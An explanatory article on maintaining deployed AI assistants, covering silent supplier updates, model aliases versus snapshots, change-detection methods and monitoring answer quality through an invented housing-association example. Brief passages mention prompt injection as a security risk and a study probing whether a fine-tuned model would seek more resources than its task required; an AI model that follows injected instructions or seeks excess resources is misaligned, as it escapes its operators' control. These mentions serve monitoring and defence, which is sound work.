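# Maintaining deployed AI systems over the long term: drift, unpatched vulnerabilities and abandoned products

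## Why a deployed AI system does not stay as it was

Maintaining a deployed AI system means checking that it still answers well, repairing it, and eventually replacing it or shutting it down. Many such systems run on a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers, which its maker sets during training and which normally do not change afterwards. A model does not wear out, and it does not learn from its users unless someone trains it again.

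An assistant that worked at launch may not keep working until somebody switches it off. The weights are only one part of the system, and several organisations change the other parts on their own schedules. The world that the assistant answers questions about also changes. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why testing before launch cannot establish whether a system will keep working. Those tests mostly happen under controlled conditions, the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and real use varies in ways that a test set does not.

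In an invented example, a housing association runs an assistant on its website that answers 5,000 questions a week from tenants. The association is the operator, the organisation that runs the service. The model belongs to a supplier, and the association's software sends it each question through an API, which lets one program make requests of another. The software also searches the association's tenancy rules and gives the model the most relevant passages before it answers.

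### The parts, and who can change them

The supplier controls the **weights** here. It can train the model further, or quantize it, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. Either change can alter the answers, and a tenant might notice a new tone or a mistake that the assistant never used to make. Precision can also differ between companies that run the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveyed what nine suppliers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes to their models, and found that only one of the hosts, Together AI, states the precision of each model it serves.

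**Serving software** loads the model and answers requests to it. It routes each request to a machine and picks each next word from the model's list of likely ones. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, says that the weights behind a model identifier do not change, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. If a previously steady model starts behaving differently, the most likely cause, according to Anthropic, is an update to that infrastructure.

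Anthropic describes the resulting differences as minor, but faults in serving can cause larger ones. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an image-encoding bug that made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. OpenAI fixed it on 25 September, three days after releasing both models, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. A tenant who sent a photograph of a damp wall before the fix could have received a worse answer with no sign of why.

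The **system prompt** is standing text that the operator places ahead of every conversation, such as instructions to answer only questions about tenancies, keep answers short and not give legal advice. A member of staff can rewrite it in a minute. Tenants may then find that the assistant's answers have become curt, or that it declines a question it answered last week.

**Safety filters** check what goes into the model and what comes out. The supplier sets most of them, and a hosting company may add its own. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not, so a question blocked on Azure may get an answer through OpenAI's API even though the model weights are the same. A tenant describing a violent neighbour, for example, might see a refusal.

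**Retrieval index.** The association's searchable collection of tenancy rules changes when staff add or remove a document. The more common problem is that the rules change but the collection doesn't, so the tenant gets a fluent answer based on last year's policy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating the search separately from the written answer. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a bad answer came from a missing document, an irrelevant passage or a misreading of the right one.

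**Connected tools** are other programs that the model can call, such as a repairs calendar, and their owners change them for their own reasons. If the repairs contractor renames a field in its booking form, the assistant may tell a tenant that a plumber is coming when the booking never went through. Naveed and colleagues warn that an invalid request or a half-finished task may not be visible from the final reply alone.

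**User interface.** The association can change the page where tenants type, and tenants notice at once if their past conversations vanish from it. A supplier that also provides the interface, as with a public chatbot, can swap the model behind the page too. Seven of the suppliers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses.

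Nobody in this arrangement sees the whole system. The association cannot inspect the supplier's router, and the supplier does not know that the rent policy changed in April. Research has the same gap. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring and found none that covered an entire production system.

### Four arrangements, by what the operator controls

How much of this the operator can keep unchanged depends on how it obtains the model. A snapshot is one fixed version with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the supplier can point at a newer version at any time. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run.

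| Arrangement | Who decides when the weights change | Who runs the serving software | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model, called by alias | The supplier | The supplier | System prompt, index, choice of tools, interface |
| Supplier's model, called by snapshot | The operator, until the supplier retires the snapshot | The supplier | The same, plus the timing of a move to a newer version |
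| Open-weight model, run by the operator | The operator | The operator | Every part except tools that others own |
| Model built into a device or app | The product's maker | The product's maker | Settings, and sometimes whether to install an update |

Providers often change which model an alias refers to. OpenAI did so with its chat-latest alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, each time recommending a named model or model family for production use instead. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes an alias that switches automatically to each new stable Gemini model. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months under the name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that calls language models, treats reliance on an alias alone as a defect because the program's behaviour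 can change even when its code does not.

An operator has to read the supplier's documentation to tell an alias from a snapshot, because the name alone is not a reliable guide. A date in the name usually marks a snapshot, but a name without one can be either. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage, but treat Anthropic's names from that generation as fixed in another.

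Even when a system uses a model snapshot, the supplier can change the router and the filters around the model, or shut down the interface that programs use to reach it. For example, OpenAI shut down its Assistants API on 26 August 2026, and software that depended on it had to move to other interfaces.

Running an open-weight model removes most of these surprises. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial control, notes that cloud models may change without notice, while models on the operator's own premises change when the operator updates them. The operator must then handle all updates, including security fixes, and for a housing association with two IT staff that extra work may outweigh the benefit.

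Customers have the least control over a model that is built into a product. The model changes when the maker sends an update, and once the maker stops sending updates, the model and its faults stay as they are.

### Supplier drift and workload drift

Drift is change over time in a system's behaviour or in how well it fits its task. Supplier drift comes from a change to the model or to how the supplier serves it. This is often a silent update, meaning that the supplier does not publicly tie the change to a named version and date. Workload drift comes from a change in what users ask or in what counts as a right answer. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction, using the terms version drift and data drift.

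Besides these two causes, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in the retrieval system, the tools and the user feedback loop. The association's own edits to its prompt or index are another cause, though it can at least look up when it made them.

Supplier drift is hard to establish from outside, even when a user suspects it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) used the public web page, which shows no fixed version, to ask several Claude models to write small pieces of software. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest that a silent change to the infrastructure was the cause. That is possible, but chance explains the result about as well, since this was a single function in a small manual trial and some identical prompts produced code that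 passed on one run and failed on another.

Workload drift can change the mix of questions a system receives or the right answers to those questions. If x is a question and y is the right answer to it, P(x) describes how likely each question is to come next, and P(y|x), the probability of y given x, describes which answer is right for a given question. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the usual technical names, feature drift for a change in P(x) and concept drift for a change in P(y|x).

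P(x) might change when the government announces a heating grant and tenants who used to ask about repairs begin asking whether they qualify. Repair questions still have the same answers but come up less often. P(y|x) changes if the association cuts the notice tenants must give before moving out from four weeks to two in April. A tenant who asks how much notice she must give then needs a different answer than she did in March, even if she uses the same words.

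Counting the topics in the question log can reveal the first change. The second may leave no trace there, since the questions look the same as before. To find it, somebody has to compare the system's answers with the current rules, and answers checked this way are scarce. Rao and colleagues cite research in which they arrive late, are expensive or do not exist.

### How unchanged weights give worse service

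Suppose that nothing on the supplier's side moves at all. The overall share of right answers is still an average over the questions that people happen to ask:

accuracy = Σ P(x) · a(x)

Here a(x) is the chance that the assistant answers question x correctly, and the sum runs over all questions. Say the invented assistant answers 90% of repair questions and 60% of heating grant questions correctly. If nine questions in ten concern repairs and the rest concern grants, its overall accuracy is 87% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6). If grant questions rise to four in ten, accuracy falls to 78% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6). At 5,000 questions a week, wrong answers rise from 650 to 1,100, even though the assistant's accuracy on each kind of question has not changed.

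The model's knowledge also ages. Anthropic's *models overview* gives each model a date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and a date at which its training data end. For one model, these are February 2025 and July 2025. Events after the training data end are missing from the weights. The retrieval index exists partly to supply this missing information, but it does so only while somebody keeps it current. When the search finds nothing useful, the model may fall back on what it learned in training.

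Users' standards can also rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". They kept 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so people were ranking the answers as before but accepting fewer of them.

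The rise persisted, at 1.30 points a month, on easy English prompts without follow-up questions, which is evidence against harder prompts as the explanation. It also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared voters with their own earlier votes, which is evidence against a change in who was voting, although they identified voters by network address and several people can share one. Changes in how the models were run are harder to rule out, since even a fixed version can run with different settings, but the trend did hold for models whose answers kept a stable length.

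How far this applies to tenants is uncertain. Arena's visitors came to compare chatbots while better ones were appearing every few months, and a tenant asking about bin collection may be less demanding. Still, a falling satisfaction score is weak evidence that the supplier changed anything.

Naveed and colleagues point out that an AI system can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of those responses falls. The usual checks on speed and uptime will not detect this decline.

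A system like the association's can fail with age in three ways. It can perform worse. It can become unsafe to expose to the public as people find flaws in the serving software, or ways to put instructions to the model inside an ordinary document (prompt injection). It can also lose the people who maintain it. If the employee who kept the index takes another job and the contractor that built the assistant closes, the association is left with an orphaned system, which tenants still use but no one maintains.

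## Knowing which model is being served

If a tenant complains in October about advice that the housing association's assistant gave her in June, staff need to know which model answered, under which instructions and with which edition of the tenancy rules, to work out what went wrong. They cannot rely on the supplier to have kept a record. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested one OpenAI model for bias in September 2025 and again a year later. The program used in 2025 did not save the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer, and by 2026 OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to supply it, so the old program code is the only remaining evidence of which model answered.

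### The operator's record

The operator should add an entry to its record whenever anyone changes part of the system. For the invented association, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | Use later |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier and host | gpt-5-2025-08-07, through OpenAI's own API | The same weights can behave differently at another host |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, reasoning off, answers up to 400 words | Defaults can differ between model versions |
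| System prompt | Version 14, full text saved | Staff can rule their own edits in or out |
| Retrieval index | Rebuilt 6 April, after the new notice rules | Dates the policy that tenants were hearing |
| Software versions | Search tool, booking connector, the library that calls the API | Separates a model problem from a program problem |
| Person responsible | Name, deputy, date of last check | Somebody has to read the supplier's notices |

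Temperature in this table is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model always or almost always picks the most likely word.

Two tests of the same model can disagree because someone changed its reasoning setting between them, a change that is easy to overlook. Many models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and operators often shorten or switch off those steps to save money. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, further trained a small open-weight model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked it about other matters, such as whether it would take more resources than its task required. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same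 weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often it happens in commercial services.

Saving the full system prompt takes almost no space and can show whether the instructions changed. Facchini's program wrote every prompt to a file in both years, and the two files match byte for byte, so a change in the instructions cannot explain the change in the answers.

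Facchini also recommends storing a version record with every response. For the association, this means adding a column to the question log for the model name that the supplier returns. However, that name is only what the supplier reports. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. According to Facchini, Google disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. The person responsible for the assistant therefore has to read changelogs too, and needs a deputy to do this during holidays.

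### Snapshot or alias

With a snapshot, the operator avoids model changes it did not ask for but keeps every fault the model had at release. Operators who use an alias get the supplier's fixes automatically, along with any new faults the supplier introduced while making them.

Both effects appeared within three months in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of two OpenAI models, partly by asking whether given numbers were prime. The March snapshot of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before doing the reasoning, so its answer was wrong even when its reasoning was right. By June this fault had largely gone, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's accuracy fell on the same questions. An operator that stayed on the March snapshots would have kept the fault in GPT-3.5 and avoided the fall in GPT-4.

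The behaviour users get through an alias can also change in ways that nobody thought to test. Kaplan describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

A snapshot name guarantees less than many operators assume. Facchini examined 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of six companies and found that four of the companies offer fixed versions. Only Anthropic promises this without qualification, and only for the weights. For example, when Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back into service on 1 July 2026, it added a new safety filter but left the weights unchanged. OpenAI states that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. Facchini was the only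 person coding the passages and had help from a language model, but published the list so that others can check each reading.

For the association, the snapshot is still the better choice for live use. Staff can test a newer version on real tenants' questions and decide when to move, within the supplier's notice period. An alias may suit an operator with nobody to watch for retirement notices, because it usually keeps working when the supplier retires the version behind it.

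### What suppliers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine suppliers on their disclosure practices. The 29 questions in their Silent Updates Scorecard include whether an operator can lock the model version, whether the supplier warns developers of changes and whether it states the version tested in its safety reports. The suppliers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points (44.4%), with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

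The answers to individual questions are more useful to an operator than the totals:

| What the supplier provides | Suppliers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| A documented snapshot that an operator can fix on | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
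| A way for an outsider to link the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |

GPT-5 illustrates the last row. OpenAI's safety report on it gives test results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers request the model by dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not list the dated version that produced each result. Even if it did, the operator would have only OpenAI's word that it was using the same weights, filters and standing instructions to answer the operator's requests.

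The alias deepseek-chat, which covered ten releases in nineteen months, is the Scorecard's clearest case of a name that stayed the same while the models behind it changed. DeepSeek kept the name so that customers' programs would keep running, and recorded the upgrades in its release notes. An operator could have used those notes to match most complaints to a release, but would have seen no change of name in its own program.

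Better identification is technically possible, because one host already offers it. Replicate, a company that runs models for others, labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if even one bit of them changes. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that the deployment is identical to the one tested, and older versions remain available for comparison. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other six hosts or at any of the nine suppliers.

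One person did all the scoring. A second author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the suppliers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. A gap of a point or two between suppliers therefore means little. The zero in the last row is more reliable because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples, but it covers only public information, and a supplier may keep excellent records internally.

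Suppliers' terms may restrict outsiders who want to measure a model themselves. Cohere's terms ban benchmarking outright, and five other suppliers prohibit competing uses in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking. An operator that intends to publish measurements should read the terms first.

### Detecting a change from log-probabilities

If the supplier does not announce changes, the operator can check for them by sending the same request repeatedly and comparing the responses. Comparing the wording of whole answers is unreliable because an unchanged model can word its answer differently each time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the log probabilities that the model assigns to tokens (words or parts of words).

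A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before generating each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 1 becomes 0, 0.5 becomes about −0.69 and 0.1 becomes about −2.30. Some suppliers return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to many suppliers through endpoints, each of which is one model at one supplier's address. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered requests, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities.

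The values wobble even when nothing has changed, because the supplier processes requests in batches with other customers' requests and spreads them over different machines. So the method compares averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token in reply, and save the log-probabilities that come back.
2. Repeat this later, to get a second group of equal size.
3. For each token that appears in either group, work out its average log-probability before and after. Where a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
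4. Take the size of the difference for each token, ignoring its sign, and average these differences over all n tokens.

In symbols, where āᵢ is the average for token i before and b̄ᵢ is its average after:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here is an invented case with two tokens and three responses in each group.

| Response | Log-probability of "Hello" | Log-probability of "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Before, 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
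| Before, 2 | −0.52 | −1.22 |
| Before, 3 | −0.51 | −1.18 |
| After, 1 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| After, 2 | −0.62 | −1.04 |
| After, 3 | −0.61 | −1.02 |

The average for "Hello" moves from −0.51 to −0.61, a difference of 0.10. The average for "It" moves from −1.20 to −1.02, a difference of 0.18. S is therefore (0.10 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.14.

Whether an S of 0.14 is large depends on how much the values vary, and a permutation test can check this without assuming how they vary. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should produce values of S about as large as the real one. For example, swapping the first response of each group lowers S to 0.04. There are 20 ways to divide six responses into two labelled groups of three. Only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give an S of at least 0.14. The p-value is the share of divisions that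 do so, which is 2/20, or 0.10.

That is weak evidence, and it is the strongest that three responses per side can give. With ten per side, there are 184,756 possible divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. In practice, a computer tries a random selection of these divisions.

#### How small a change it finds

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange from five open-weight models and 58 altered versions of each. Some versions had 1 to 512 steps of extra training, while others had weights removed or random noise added. The researchers measured how well three methods distinguished altered models from unaltered ones.

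The measure, AUC, is the chance that a comparison involving a real change gets a higher score than a comparison of a model with itself. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares answer texts | 25 prompts, 50 tokens of answer each | 0.670 | $146 |

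The costs are based on one round of requests an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. At that pace the operator needs ten hours to collect ten new responses, so monitoring for fourteen cents does not give an immediate alert.

Log-probability tracking is clearly cheaper, but it is less certain that it is more accurate than the quiz, because the 95% ranges overlap (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944). The difference is clearer for very small changes. With an AUC of 0.9 as the standard, log-probability tracking detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the quiz needed about one in 16 to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a low-compute form of extra training that alters a model only slightly.

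#### What it found at real suppliers

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025, comparing each run of 24 readings with the 24 before it. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average at that endpoint.

They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. A host can change the numerical precision or serving software of these models, even though customers might expect them to be the most stable because their published weights are fixed. Companies that host open-weight models ran most of the observed endpoints, so this count does not show that open-weight models change more often than others.

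These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the suppliers knows what happened. When the researchers asked, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A harmless change may also trigger an alarm. At one endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, and the researchers suspect a superficial change in how the software splits up text.

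The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it misses changes that affect only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. It also depends on the supplier's cooperation. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

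### Detecting a change from near-ties

Most endpoints return only text, without log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses text alone to detect changes almost as well as log-probabilities would allow. The method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), relies on prompts for which the model has two equally likely first tokens.

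The arithmetic shows why such prompts help. A model gives each token a score, and if the top two scores differ by Δ, then at temperature T the leader's chance of winning against the runner-up is:

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

Suppose the two tokens tie exactly, and a small change to the model then puts one token's logit 0.01 above the other's. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take well over 100,000 requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of requests is enough. A prompt with a clear favourite would not reveal the change, because at low temperature the model gives the same token before and after.

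Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they occur in practice because computers round numbers. Small variations between machines can also tip a near-tie either way.

To set up the method, the operator sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then sends each of these prompts 50 times to learn the normal mix of answers. Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each. If a prompt that used to produce two words about equally often now produces only one, something has probably changed. Three replies can agree by chance, so the method uses several prompts and the researchers looked for shifts that lasted.

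On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost about $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method reached 0.88 for $67. Log-probability tracking did slightly better than B3IT, but it is only possible where suppliers allow it.

Suitable prompts were easy to find. The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 suppliers, and found at least one such prompt at 73% of them after trying 1,000 candidates. The figure rose to 78% with more candidates and with models that must reason before they answer. Knowing which prompts work for one model is almost no help in predicting which will work for another, so the operator has to search again after every change of model.

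Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used the 131 endpoints to test availability. For monitoring, they checked a separate, earlier group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two others may reflect a similar swap of a DeepSeek model. The remaining five have no public explanation.

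One confirmed case out of eight is little evidence, but it is more than the 2025 field study had. It is also the kind of change a small operator most needs to hear about, because a program asking for the old Mistral model would have kept running without an error. The association's staff could use either method to decide when to rerun their own tests, but not to judge whether the answers tenants receive had got worse.

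### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

A change in how a model answers can be mistaken for a decline in its ability, as happened with GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. Many users believed that it was deteriorating, and a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou seemed to confirm this. GPT-4's accuracy on their prime-number test fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4, and it called almost every number composite (not prime).

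In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that people were mistaking a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities in a long and costly first round of training. Later, cheaper fine-tuning shapes which of those abilities it displays. A model may therefore stop doing something it could still do under a different prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have got full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite", and neither was checking. Even when the March snapshot listed the divisors to try, it did not carry out the divisions.

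The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the paper, which added 500 composite numbers. This answers part of the objection, since a model that always says "prime" would now score 50%, but many of the added composites are easy to identify. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew them at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are harder to spot. On the revised test, a model that said "prime" unless the number ended in an even digit or a 5 would get every prime and 67% of the composites right, for an overall score of about 84%, the same as the March result.

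This does not prove that March GPT-4 worked that way. When the researchers read its reasoning on eight numbers, they judged it mostly sound, and seven of the eight conclusions were correct. But a model could get the same score by actually checking the numbers or by using a good shortcut.

The coding result had a similar weakness. The test measured whether GPT-4's reply would run as a program exactly as written, and the June snapshot had started adding text around its code. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

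Nobody in this dispute denied that behaviour had changed, and chance does not explain the change. Kaplan notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same version again, its answers disagreed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time in the two cases they report. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that a change of behaviour can break a product as thoroughly as a loss of ability. If the association's booking program accepts only a bare "yes" or "no" and the model starts adding a friendly sentence, bookings fail even if the model remains just as capable.

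The 2023 comparison tested March and June versions that OpenAI offered as separate snapshots with separate names. It therefore cannot show that suppliers alter models in secret, although it is often cited as evidence that they do. The harder case is when requests to the same dated model name produce different results at different times.

### One dated model, a year apart

Facchini's first study has that design. On 14 September 2025 and again on 14 September 2026, the same program asked gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to act as an investor, read a fixed pitch for a language-learning company, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name, gender, origin and university varied. Each round had 5,400 requests.

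Facchini measured nine effects of these details on the amount using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In 2025, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more than founders from less prestigious universities (d = 0.47). A year later, d was 0.37 and the average gap had shrunk from €16,950 to €12,966. The advantage of French names over White American ones had also fallen, from 0.30 to zero.

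The strength of this evidence depends on whether the unit of analysis is the request or the founder name. If each request counts separately, with 5,400 on each side of the comparison, several of these shifts are statistically clear. But the requests used only 36 founder names, and a result meant to apply to founders in general should not depend on a few of them. When Facchini treated the name as the unit and corrected for testing nine effects, no single effect had reliably changed. A joint test of all nine still found a difference between the years (p = 0.005). The overall pattern of bias therefore probably changed, but the data cannot establish which part of it did.

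A difference over a year means little without knowing how much the model varies from one run to the next. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two samples of the same model to see how far the difference is from zero. Facchini had something close to this in a third run, five weeks after the second. It gave d = 0.38 for prestigious universities, against 0.37 in the second, and no effect had detectably changed. The effect for prestigious universities shifted ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. The effect for female founders shifted by the same amount over both periods, so its change over the year may be noise.

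However, a single repeat of gpt-4.1 is a weak baseline. Over the same five weeks, Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1, whose name also stayed the same, rose from 0.71 to 0.88 on the university effect, and the shift held under the stricter test. Either something changed at Anthropic in October or some models vary more between runs than gpt-4.1 did.

There are two further reasons for caution. Facchini acknowledges settling on the hypothesis only after collecting both years' data. The 2025 program also did not save the returned model name, so there is a small chance that the first round reached a different model from the one it requested. If the change is real, its cause is unknown. OpenAI may have altered the machines, filters or default settings, or replaced the model.

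### Why the two findings can both be true

The 2025 field study of log-probabilities found no change at any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints it monitored. This need not contradict Facchini, because the two barely overlap in time. The field study's hourly readings ended by December 2025, so they do not cover about nine months of Facchini's year.

Seeing zero changes at OpenAI is also weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. Monitoring time across all 19 of its endpoints totals 6.9 years. If changes arrive at random and independently, seeing none in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.43 changes a year at each endpoint. At that rate, an endpoint has roughly a one-in-three chance of changing within twelve months. The count also leaves out changes too small to trigger the alarm, which was deliberately strict.

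The two studies also measure different things. Chauvin and colleagues record the first token of a model's reply to the letter "x". They can date a change to within a day or so, but can't determine whether it matters to users. For example, a new filter that acts only on questions about people's backgrounds might not affect their readings. Facchini measured a kind of decision that a business might delegate to a model, and so could detect a change that matters to users. But Facchini's two readings were a year apart, so they can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual, or in which month it happened.

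Running both on the same model would have settled more than running either alone. OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests after the restriction on OpenRouter. At the prices in the 2025 study, hourly readings of gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 from one September to the next would have cost about 14 cents in total. They could have shown when the change happened, provided that it affected the first token.

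## Measuring whether the answers are still good enough

The association cannot tell from its tests for supplier changes, or from its usual checks on uptime, speed and errors, whether tenants now get worse advice. If the notice period drops from four weeks to two in April and the assistant still answers "four weeks", the tenant pays two weeks' unnecessary rent, but the checks show a successful request, a normal response time and no errors.

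An operator can organise the search for such mistakes as follows:

1. Choose a few outcomes that matter to the people using the service.
2. Build a regression set, a fixed collection of test cases to run before and after every change.
3. Draw a random sample of live conversations for people to review.
4. Add a model as an automated grader, and keep checking it against human reviewers.
5. Set the alarm thresholds before looking at the results.
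6. Name the person who responds to each alarm.

### Choosing what to measure

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories in their March 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. They report over 250 attendees in total, but their counts for the three workshops add up to 216.

| Category | What the housing association might check |
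|---|---|
| Functionality | Do answers agree with the current tenancy rules? |
| Operations | Is the assistant available, and how long do tenants wait? |
| Human factors | Do tenants understand the answers and know when to call a person? |
| Security | Can a message or document make the assistant ignore its instructions? |
| Compliance | Does the service follow the law and the supplier's terms? |
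| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of tenants consistently get worse help? |

A small operator cannot measure all of this well. The association might start by checking whether answers match the rules, whether emergencies reach a person, and whether a repair the assistant says it booked appears in the contractor's calendar. Staff can answer each question with a yes or no. Satisfaction surveys are easier to run but harder to interpret. One workshop attendee warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

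How accurate the answers need to be depends on the harm a wrong one could do. A wrong bin collection day is a nuisance, but bad advice about a gas leak could kill someone. The association might therefore tolerate some errors overall but investigate every failure on a separate set of emergency questions. Even if the assistant passes all 60 questions in an independent emergency set, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.

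### Building the regression set

A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. The best questions for a regression set are real past questions from every common topic, plus every question the assistant once got badly wrong. Each case should include the facts a right answer must contain, the rule behind them and the date somebody last checked that rule.

Staff should grade the content and ignore the wording, which varies from run to run. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to GPT-4o mini 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. On average, distinct replies made up 24% of the runs, or roughly five to seven versions of each answer. This small test compared only words, so it does not show how often the versions disagreed on a fact. The variation is still a good reason to run each regression question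 several times and record how often the answer passes.

The set loses its value if staff keep editing the system prompt until every case passes, because the assistant may then do well on those questions without improving on others. Attendees at the NIST workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people work to improve the measure itself. The association can reduce the risk by hiding a third of the cases from whoever edits the prompt.

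### When users start asking different things

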